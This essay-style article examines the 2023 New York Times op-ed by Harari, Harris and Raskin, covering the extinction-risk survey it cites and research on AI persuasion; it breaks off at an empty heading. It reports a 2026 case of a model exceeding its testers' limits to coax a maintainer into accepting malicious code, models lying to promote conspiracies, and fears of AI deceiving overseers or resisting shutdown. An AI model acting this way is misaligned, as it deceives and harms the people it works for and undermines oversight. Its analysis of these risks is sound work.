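# "You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill ...": the 2023 essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin on AI, language and democracy

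## The essay, its authors and the talk behind it

*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* is a guest essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, published in The New York Times on 24 March 2023. They argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) that has mastered language can manipulate the culture people have built out of language. They think democracy could break down as a result, so societies should slow the spread of such systems to gain time. Harari is a historian. Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for criticising social media. Two weeks before the essay was published, Harris and Raskin gave a talk in San Francisco called "The AI Dilemma", and much of the essay comes from it.

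### The three authors

Harari, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of the human species. The journalist Ezra Klein, introducing *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026), said that Harari's bestsellers really have one major topic, cooperation. In a passage of *Sapiens* that the writer Nat Eliason excerpts, Harari writes that gossip can hold together a group of about 150 people, but anything larger, from an archaic tribe to a modern state, needs myths that its members share. He argues that strangers can work together because they believe the same story, and can change how they work together by changing the story. In 1789, for example, the French population switched "almost overnight" from believing in the divine right of kings to believing in the sovereignty of the people. This view of history gives those who hold it reason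 to worry about machines that can produce stories.

Harris comes from the industry he criticises. He sold a start-up, Apture, to Google, and told the podcast Capitalisn't that he was friends with many of the people who built the big platforms. By the time of his Stanford talk, *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017), he was running a campaign called Time Well Spent. He argued that human brains, because of how they evolved, are no match for the designers and companies whose apps compete for attention all day. In this business, which critics call the attention economy, platforms earn money from the time users spend on them, so they have a reason to keep people scrolling.

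Harris says in a transcript on The Singju Post that Raskin's father began the Macintosh project before Steve Jobs took it over. Raskin has worked since 2017 on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to decode animal communication. He told the San Francisco audience that he had recently made a Spanish tutor with ChatGPT in about 15 minutes. He and Harris featured prominently in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who introduced them that evening, said the film had reached 100 million people.

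Harari and Harris had been trading ideas for years. In their joint WIRED interview, *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, Thompson (2018) asked Harari what it means to hack a human being. Harari answered that it means understanding what goes on inside a person well enough to predict, and then usually manipulate, what that person will do. Harris took up the word and told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that it probably came from Harari. In the 2023 essay, "hack" has a wider sense, with a whole culture as the target and the production of language as the tool. Hacking in Harari's 2018 account depended on detailed knowledge of the individual, and Harari, Harris and Raskin never say whether a language model needs that too.

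### From ChatGPT to the essay

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. According to figures Harris showed in the talk, it reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text. Raskin told the audience that developers train it by removing words from a sentence and having the program predict them, or by having it predict the words that come next. After enough of this training, the program can write. In 2017 researchers invented a design called the transformer, and the same method turned out to work on much more than text. Developers can cut a picture into patches, or a recording into tiny units of sound, line them up, and train the program to predict the missing piece. This is why the essay describes AI as able to generate language "whether with words,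 sounds or images".

Harris recalled in another conversation on The Singju Post that in January 2023 he and Raskin interviewed what he calls the top 100 people in AI and turned the interviews into a presentation. They showed it to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the page for the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The best-known version is the one they gave in San Francisco on 9 March to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March. The essay appeared on 24 March, and the Center released the podcast of the talk the same day. The video went up on 5 April, and one copy of the page for the Center for Humane Technology's video *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) shows 3.4 million views.

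The essay's wording has changed slightly since it first appeared. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, a Fortune report published the same afternoon as the essay, quoted a closing line about upgrading institutions for "a post-A.I. world". A copy of the essay that a reader saved on Readwise has the same words, but a printout from 30 April has "an A.I. world". The other differences are even smaller, and the argument is the same in both versions.

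### The title

The headline alludes to the 1999 film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humanity docile inside a computer simulation that almost everyone takes for the real world. A rebel leader offers the hero a blue pill, which will let him wake up in his bed and go on believing whatever he likes, or a red pill, which will show him the truth. The rest of the headline, "and We're Out of Blue Pills", means that comfortable ignorance is no longer an option.

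The pills in the title don't appear in the essay. Harari and colleagues use *The Matrix* only to argue that an AI that has mastered language could trap people in a world of illusions without wiring itself into their brains, which the film's makers assumed machines would have to do to control society. Harris had already used the image in Chicago Booth's *Two Billion 'Truman Shows'*, where he described social media as a "matrix" with two billion people plugged in and two or three companies in control.

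The headline doesn't quite fit the text. The authors fear that a "curtain of illusions" will come down without anyone noticing, which in the film's terms would mean too many blue pills and too few red ones. The mismatch may be simply because newspaper editors usually write the headlines. The print edition, on page 18 of section A, used a plainer headline, "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us", which paraphrases the essay's last sentence.

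### The argument in seven steps

Harari and colleagues write in images and questions more than in premises, but a chain of reasoning runs underneath:

1. Many AI researchers see a serious risk of catastrophe from future AI systems.
2. Language underlies human culture. Law, money, religion and nations all arise from it.
3. AI has mastered language, so it can manipulate culture.
4. Social media shows what to expect, because a far more primitive AI has already damaged society there.
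5. Democracy is a conversation, and it fails when AI corrupts the language in which people hold it.
6. Once politics, the economy and daily life depend on the technology, it is too late to correct the harm.
7. Leaders should therefore buy time, upgrade institutions and learn to master AI.

The essay supports these steps very unevenly. Its opening cites a 2022 survey in which half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at 10 percent or more. But the survey concerns a different danger from the rest of the essay, which is about what language models will do to culture and politics. Removing the survey would take away a reason for alarm, but the argument from language to democracy doesn't depend on it.

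Harari, Harris and Raskin state that language underlies culture and illustrate this with a list that runs from myth and law to computer code. This is fair enough in a newspaper, since Harari had made the case at book length. They give less support for the claim that AI can manipulate culture, which needs more. They link to news reports about GPT-4, ChatGPT's school essays, cloned celebrity voices and AI-generated art, but these show what AI can produce, not whether its output can move people against their interests. The strongest wording of the claim, that AI knows how to exploit the mind's weaknesses "with superhuman efficiency", appears inside a question about what living in such a world would be like, so readers have accepted the premise by the time they finish the question. The only comparison the essay makes is with chess, where no human can now beat a computer.

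The essay supports its claims about social media with evidence, though only through links to two Wall Street Journal investigations of what Facebook knew about its own products and an NBC report on a poll in which 61 percent of Republicans still doubted Joe Biden's election. Its argument about democracy is a short deduction that holds if one accepts that language can be "hacked" at all. The only precedent it gives for the claim that correction comes too late is social media, which Harari, Harris and Raskin say nobody has fixed because too many institutions have become "entangled with it".

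Harari, Harris and Raskin call social media the first contact with AI. They use it as evidence that companies will use the new systems harmfully, which the ability to manipulate would not show by itself, and that nobody will manage to repair the damage afterwards. If the history of social media is less clear than they suggest, the support for both claims is weaker.

Harari, Harris and Raskin answer two objections. They grant that AI may well help to cure cancer and solve the climate crisis, but argue that the height of the "skyscraper of benefits" is irrelevant if the foundation gives way. They also respond to the worry that the West would lose to China if it slowed down, arguing that uncontrolled deployment could be what makes the West lose.

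### What the talk contained and the essay left out

The talk lasts a little over an hour. It begins with a music video that Raskin made with AI in less than 48 hours. Harris also compares the moment to 1944 in the opening, saying he feels as if Robert Oppenheimer had rung him from inside the Manhattan Project to ask for outside help. The talk then turns to the survey and the aeroplane that half its engineers distrust, which also opens the essay.

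Next, Harris and Raskin set out three rules of technology. The first is that a new technology creates a new class of responsibilities. Raskin's example was the right to privacy, which the jurist Louis Brandeis had to invent once mass-produced cameras came onto the market. The second is that if the technology confers power, it starts a race, and the third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers do not coordinate. They illustrated the rules with social media, where no single company could leave the race for attention. The essay does not state the rules, though it keeps the phrase "race to dominate the market" and the demand that "godlike powers" come with matching responsibility. The rules let an audience see why well-meaning companies would deploy too fast. Without them, readers of the essay have to take largely on trust how the race works.

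The essay also omits the speakers' name for the new systems, "Gollem-class AIs". The name combines generative large language multi-modal models with the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore. They chose it because large models acquire abilities that their makers did not plan. Raskin described models that could not do arithmetic at one size but could at a larger one, and said that no one could predict the change. The essay has only the remark that "we don't know much about" the alien intelligence we have summoned.

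The demonstrations took up much of the hour. Raskin had pasted an email server's code into GPT, asked it to find weaknesses and write a script to exploit them, and quickly got working code. He played a recording in which a program had continued someone's speech in the same voice, using only three seconds of real audio. He had also posed as a 13-year-old on Snapchat and told its new chatbot about a planned trip with a much older man, which the chatbot encouraged. These vivid examples bear on fraud, computer security and child safety, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can reshape a whole culture, so leaving them out does not much weaken the essay's central claim.

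The part about language was already in the talk, credited to Harari. Raskin quoted him as saying that AI is to "the virtual and symbolic world" what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. He also compared machine-made persuasion to a "zero-day vulnerability" in humanity's operating system. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before anyone has a fix. This passage took only a few minutes of the talk but became the centre of the essay, and most of the rest of the essay comes from Harris and Raskin.

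Some claims were milder in the essay than in the talk. "2024 will be the last human election" became a statement that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". Harris had spoken of half of AI researchers and of extinction, while the essay refers to half of "those surveyed" and adds severe disempowerment as an alternative. Elsewhere the essay was less cautious. Harris had told his audience that he was not calling the models "agentic", meaning that they have goals and pursue them, and that the talk was not about an "AGI apocalypse", in which a machine smarter than humans escapes control. The essay omits both cautions and describes AI as "seizing the master key to civilization". Five weeks later, Harari went further in a solo article for The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*. He wrote that AI had "hacked" the operating system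 of civilisation, whereas the wording in the Times was that AI "can now hack" it.

The essay also offers world leaders fewer remedies than the San Francisco talk did, with no comparable list of proposals. In the talk, Harris and Raskin asked for a selective slowdown of public deployment while research continued. They also relayed proposals that developers should know who receives their models and pay for harm done by leaked ones, and they wanted the heads of the laboratories to discuss the matter on national television.

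### First reactions

Mollman noticed this at once, writing in Fortune that the authors "offer no specific ideas on regulations or legislation". His article is otherwise a sympathetic summary, and it sets their plea for time beside a similar one from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A day later Roger Berkowitz, in *AI Devouring Human Culture* (2023), for the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, called the essay a "more dismal" take on AI and said the danger lay in AI's capacity to consume human culture. His comment is one paragraph, followed by four paragraphs of the essay. Both Berkowitz and Fortune's headline name only Harari, which gives him credit for much of what Harris and Raskin had been saying on stage.

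The most detailed early response came from the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023), who went through the essay almost line by line on Twitter on 25 March. He loved the comparison with drug testing and the passage on democracy as conversation, and he called the recommendations "spot on". He objected to the aeroplane analogy and to the inference from fluent text to manipulation, and he answered the forecast for 2028 with "Nope". He also pointed out that social media companies already used large language models, such as Facebook's RoBERTa, so "chatbots" would better describe the essay's "second contact". His larger complaint was that talk of godlike powers is free advertising for the companies that Harari, Harris and Raskin want to restrain.

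Steven Levy of WIRED raised a similar objection to the talk in his column that March, "How to Start an AI Panic". He was in the audience, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes Levy as agreeing that companies should be thoughtful in releasing AI, but finding it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse".

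## The aeroplane comparison and the survey of AI researchers

Harari, Harris and Raskin begin by asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say there is "a 10 percent chance the plane will crash" and kill everyone on board. Lohre reprints the passage in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*. The authors then cite a 2022 survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". Half of those surveyed, they write, put the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent or more.

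The survey exists and includes the 10 percent figure, but Harari, Harris and Raskin misdescribe its respondents and chose the highest of three results.

AI Impacts, a small research group that studies how AI may develop, ran the survey in the summer of 2022. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and whose email addresses it could find. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 percent. Respondents did not have to work at a leading AI company, and many people who publish at these conferences work at universities. A closer aviation equivalent would be people who publish papers on aeronautics, only some of whom helped to build this aircraft.

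### Three questions about catastrophe

The survey's general question about the future started from the assumption that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5 percent, but the mean was 14 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 9 percent of respondents put the worst outcome at 50 percent or more, up from 3 percent in 2016. In all, 48 percent gave it at least 10 percent, while a quarter gave it zero. On average, respondents still thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, by 50 percent to 31.

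"Extremely bad" could mean many things, so AI Impacts added two more specific questions in 2022 and gave them to different random groups. One group estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5 percent. The other group answered the same question with a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median was 10 percent, which is the result Harari, Harris and Raskin used.

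This result is strange because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could destroy humanity. People could also use AI to do it on purpose, for instance by designing a weapon. Every catastrophe that counts under the question about control also counts under the broader question, so it is inconsistent to give the narrower one a higher probability. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be noise, since different people answered the two questions. It also suggests that respondents may have fallen for the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a story more likely when it fits a familiar picture.

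The choice of question matters less than a median of "10 percent instead of 5" suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent on the broader question and 51 percent did so on the question about control, a difference that could be due to chance. "Nearly half" would have been roughly right for any of the three questions. Harari and colleagues could also have written that the typical researcher put the risk at 5 percent, which is just as accurate for two of the three and sounds much less alarming.

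### The critics and Katja Grace's reply

Several public figures repeated the claim in 2023, and critics soon disputed it. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin wrote that Harari, Harris and others were spreading an untrue claim, and he referred readers to a fact-check of it by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

One complaint was that very few people had answered the question, and the published data support it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2022, 162 people answered the question about control and 149 answered the broader one. Half of 162 is 81 people, but a reader of the essay would assume that half meant 350 or more.

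Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on 31 October 2025. She explained that the small groups are deliberate, because sending most questions to a random fraction of respondents lets AI Impacts fit more questions into a short survey, and a random fraction represents the rest without bias. She is right. With 162 answers, chance could move the share who gave 10 percent or more by about eight percentage points either way, which is not enough to turn "half" into "few".

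Grace also denies that unworried researchers skipped the questions or gave up on the survey. In 2023, on average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it, and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. She calculates that the median would still have been 5 percent even if everyone who left or skipped had been among the least worried.

Grace's figures are from the 2023 survey, however, and her defence is weaker for the 2022 survey, which the essay cites. Grace and colleagues report that only 536 of the 738 respondents, or 73 percent, finished the 2022 survey. Under the same worst-case assumption, that everyone who dropped out was less worried than everyone who stayed, the true median would be the answer about a third of the way up from the lowest, which is probably below 10 percent. Nobody has shown that the people who left were unworried, and they may have run out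 of patience.

Random assignment can't correct for the researchers who never replied, 83 percent of those contacted in 2022. If worried people are more likely to take part, the results will exaggerate the worry. Grace thinks this effect is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50. She grants that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, but only about 10 percent of respondents in 2023 reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent. This is her best evidence, since people who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to promote a view of it.

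Other objections concern the questions and who answered them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a report on the 2023 survey, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the questions and declined to take part, because some of them told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes does include that assumption, but the questions that name extinction and disempowerment do not, and the answers were similar. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without describing how it might happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely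 to respond. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.

Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, and Grace concedes part of it. She writes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction and how much to other disasters, and that calling all of it extinction risk can mislead. Harari, Harris and Raskin mention disempowerment in their sentence about the survey, but their aeroplane comparison describes a crash that kills everyone on board.

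### Later surveys

The 2023 survey was much larger. AI Impacts added four more conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses, from 15 percent of the people it contacted. The results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
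| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The medians stayed about the same, which is a fairly good answer to the complaint about sample size. Responses to the general question were less pessimistic, with the mean probability for "extremely bad" falling from 14 to 9 percent and the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent falling from 48 to 38 percent.

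AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace still described the results as "coming soon", and AI Impacts had posted nothing newer on its blog by mid-April 2026. The results still seem to be unpublished, since in November *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the 2023 survey for the views of AI researchers.

Surveys by other groups mostly found less concern, though their questions differed. Grace and colleagues list several, including a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, in which 36 percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also list a forecasting study from the same year, in which AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record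 of prediction, put it at 0.38 percent. University College London later polled 4,260 AI researchers, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9 percent saw more risks than benefits. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm can still think there is a 5 percent chance that it ends very badly.

Unease seems to have grown since then. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers questioned in a new poll favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

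### Where the comparison fails

Giansiracusa, the mathematician who went through the essay on Twitter, called the aeroplane comparison "wildly misleading". He argued that engineers base a crash rate on well-understood physics and data from real flights, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". He added that AI experts have an interest in making their technology look powerful, whereas no airline gains by telling passengers that flying is dangerous.

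He is right that the numbers are guesses, and Grace and colleagues say much the same. They warn that experts are often poor forecasters and that small changes in wording greatly changed the answers. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task better than humans by 2047, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2116, although the two should arrive at about the same time. In another study they cite, college graduates estimated the risk from AI as nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events.

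The 2023 respondents badly underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI revealed that a team of its AI agents had solved a famous one, the Navier–Stokes problem (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). This error doesn't directly indicate whether the respondents' estimates of catastrophe are too high or too low, but it is a reason not to treat 10 percent as a measurement.

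The comparison still has some force despite Giansiracusa's objection. If the engineers admitted that they had no data and no way to calculate the risk, but half of them still guessed 10 percent, few passengers would be reassured. Grace makes the related point that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey proves them wrong even if every number in it is a guess. A wish to impress investors is also a poor explanation for the experts' answers to an anonymised academic survey, especially when they don't work for the AI companies.

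A bigger problem is that the plane in the comparison already exists and its passengers are ready to board, while the survey's respondents were asked about "future" AI, with no date given. The survey closed in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Harari, Harris and Raskin keep the word "future" when they report the results, but in the next sentence they say that companies building "today's large language models" are racing to put humanity on "that plane". Respondents who feared a system decades away were not giving an opinion on GPT-4.

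The survey respondents were also thinking about a different kind of disaster. The essay's highest figure comes from a question about humans losing control of advanced AI, which is close to the "AGI apocalypse" that Harris had told his San Francisco audience was not his subject. The rest of the essay describes harm that language models could do even while companies can still switch them off. Nothing in the survey suggests that respondents took "permanent and severe disempowerment" to include humanity living inside machine-made illusions, though the phrase could be stretched to cover it.

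AI Impacts asked about a danger similar to the essay's only in its 2023 survey, seven months after the essay appeared. Of the 1,345 researchers who rated a list of worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, 79 percent thought that AI manipulating large-scale trends in public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 86 percent thought the same of the spread of false information. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, found that false information was among the five most severe harms they expected over the next five years. These results would have suited the essay far better than the extinction figure, but they are not probabilities. Grace and colleagues note that a respondent may find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both.

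### What laboratory staff said in September 2026

Three and a half years after the essay, some of the people who build these systems began to talk publicly like the engineers in its aeroplane comparison. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the text-prediction stage of a model's training. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views.

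Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then backed Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. McGreevy (2026) reported the statement in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

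These people fit the essay's description much better than conference authors do. Hubinger's claim is also stronger than the survey's, because it sets a limit of ten years and covers only the death of all humans, not disempowerment. But three prominent people who chose to speak can't show whether half of their colleagues agree. The nearest thing to a head count is a petition from July 2026, though signing it is not the same as estimating the odds of extinction. According to CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the petition to ask the US government to help slow the release of the most advanced models.

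Giansiracusa's suspicion about motives came up again. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Marketing is an unlikely motive for Coxon, who had just left the company and was accusing it of recklessness. Axios also points out that a 10 percent estimate can be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Hubinger's number would then be no more of a measurement than those in the survey.

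Axios later used an aircraft comparison too, apparently without reference to the essay. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that "the next generation of aircraft" had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This version is more accurate than the one in the Times because it places the danger in machines that nobody has built yet. Axios attributes such estimates to fears of biological weapons, devastating cyberattacks, and systems that deceive their overseers, resist shutdown or improve themselves too fast for anyone to contain. It does not mention the manipulation of culture through language among these fears.

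## Can AI manipulate a culture through language?

The essay's central claim is that AI can hack language, which Harari and colleagues call "the operating system of human culture", and so change what people believe and what their institutions do. The claim holds only if money, law, nations and gods exist because people share stories about them, and if whoever produces the most effective language can change those stories.

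### Money as a shared story

Harari defended the first premise at more length in his April 2023 article for The Economist, which Ynet republished as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. His most useful example is money. He writes that banknotes are coloured paper and that more than 90 percent of money is only digital information on computers. Its value comes from the stories that bankers, finance ministers and cryptocurrency gurus tell about it.

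A shopkeeper accepts a $20 bill because she expects her wholesaler to accept it, and the wholesaler expects the same of the farmer. If they all lost this expectation at once, the bill would buy nothing, though the paper would be unchanged.

But the expectation rests on law and habit as well as stories. The US government collects taxes in dollars and can seize the property of people who don't pay. Employers and landlords have signed contracts in dollars, and courts enforce them. Most people use dollars out of habit, without a theory of why they are worth anything. A brilliant speech against the dollar would not change these laws, contracts or habits.

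Language has more power over institutions that depend on confidence and that people can leave quickly. If a rumour spreads that a bank is failing, even depositors who doubt it have reason to withdraw their money, because they expect others to do so. These withdrawals can ruin a sound bank. Governments responded with deposit insurance, which removes most customers' reason to withdraw. Harari's examples of "extremely capable storytellers" are Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff. Their stories did great damage for years, but all three went to prison for fraud after customers wanted their money back or, in Holmes's case, after someone checked her company's blood tests.

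The second premise is weak in a different way, because people already live among competing persuaders, such as parties, churches, advertisers and relatives. An AI that argues well is one more, and its opponents can use AI too. Giansiracusa objected to the essay's comparison with chess because chess is a rigid game, while in politics or religion "winning isn't even defined". But winning can be defined narrowly as changing a listener's opinion, and researchers have tested whether AI can do that.

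### Does fluency amount to manipulation?

Giansiracusa's main objection was that GPT-4 produced fluent language but had no data on whether a conversation changed what a user did later. Donald Trump, by contrast, could watch how his crowds reacted to a speech and what they did afterwards, and Google knows which advertisements a person is likely to click. Giansiracusa therefore thought GPT-4 could manipulate people only by accident.

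In their talk, Harris and Raskin had described AlphaPersuade, a way round this problem. They named it after AlphaGo, a program that became better at the board game Go than any human by playing against itself millions of times. In AlphaPersuade, two AI players each receive a secret topic, and each tries to get the other to say positive things about its own topic. The one that succeeds more often wins. Raskin said that this was already possible and that the resulting AI would be better at persuasion than any known human.

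A program can learn everything it needs about Go by playing itself, because the rules determine who wins. The analogy with AlphaPersuade is imperfect because its players learn what persuades another AI, which may not be what persuades a person.

Ordinary models turned out not to need such training. In experiments in 2025, 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 language models. The experiments compared, among other things, eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling the model to supply a lot of information worked best. The researchers did the measuring that Giansiracusa said GPT-4 could not do, and anyone can now copy the instruction.

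Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave that instruction to commercial models and compared them with people. To test whether feedback helps, they also showed 43 expert debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said at any point. After about eight hours with this tool, the debaters were one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. Seeing the effect of one's words seems to matter less than Giansiracusa assumed, at least over a few hours.

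Giansiracusa also wrote that systems like GPT-4 do not plan their actions, and that manipulation by AI was a risk at the end of "a long road". It came sooner than that phrase suggests. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cyber security challenge went beyond what its testers had allowed and tried to talk the human maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The model used language as a means to an end and could check the result.

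### What the experiments found

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers subtracted any change in the ratings of people who had chatted about a neutral subject.

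The researchers made it as easy as they could for the humans. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
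| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual human did better than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence a person, while the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

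So Harari, Harris and Raskin were right that AI would become better than people at persuasion, at least in writing and with strangers. But they expected it to exploit "the weaknesses, biases and addictions of the human mind", and the experiments suggest that its advantage came from writing more, and faster, than people can. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

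Other experiments also suggest that AI persuades mainly through information. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested chatbots on people who believed in conspiracy theories. A chatbot that offered facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that tried to persuade. One that had to persuade without evidence did clearly worse. Argyle (2025) found little benefit from tailoring messages to individuals or from interaction, compared with a single generic message. AI therefore seems not to need the harder method in Harari's 2018 account of hacking humans, which depended on knowing each person intimately.

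If people are changing their minds because they have heard more facts, "hacking" may be the wrong word. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgment by deceiving them.

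In practice, persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate, because listeners could not tell which reasons were good. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and that people who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to suspect any. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans. When allowed to lie, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. This is manipulation, and the models needed only an instruction to do it. It was also fairly easy to prevent or undo. Models told to give only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies, a later correction reversed the effect, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

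### Arguing with bots

Harari also worried about conversations with AI, writing in The Economist that it is "utterly pointless" for us to try to change a bot's declared opinions, while the bot could refine its messages until they persuade us. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed matters such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI, like Harari, saw little point in trying to persuade it. This led them to argue back less and made them more likely to change their own minds.

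This is a problem for the first regulation Harari proposed, which would require an AI to disclose that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested such a label on 60 British policy issues and found it had little effect. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them worked better, reducing the chatbot's influence on every issue by an estimated two points or more. *Just the Facts* found that a similar warning did not clearly reduce the influence on people who believed in conspiracy theories, so the warning may not work on every subject. Harari's rule would still tell people when they are talking to an AI, which they may want to know for other reasons, but it would do little to protect their opinions.

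### Effect, reach and durability

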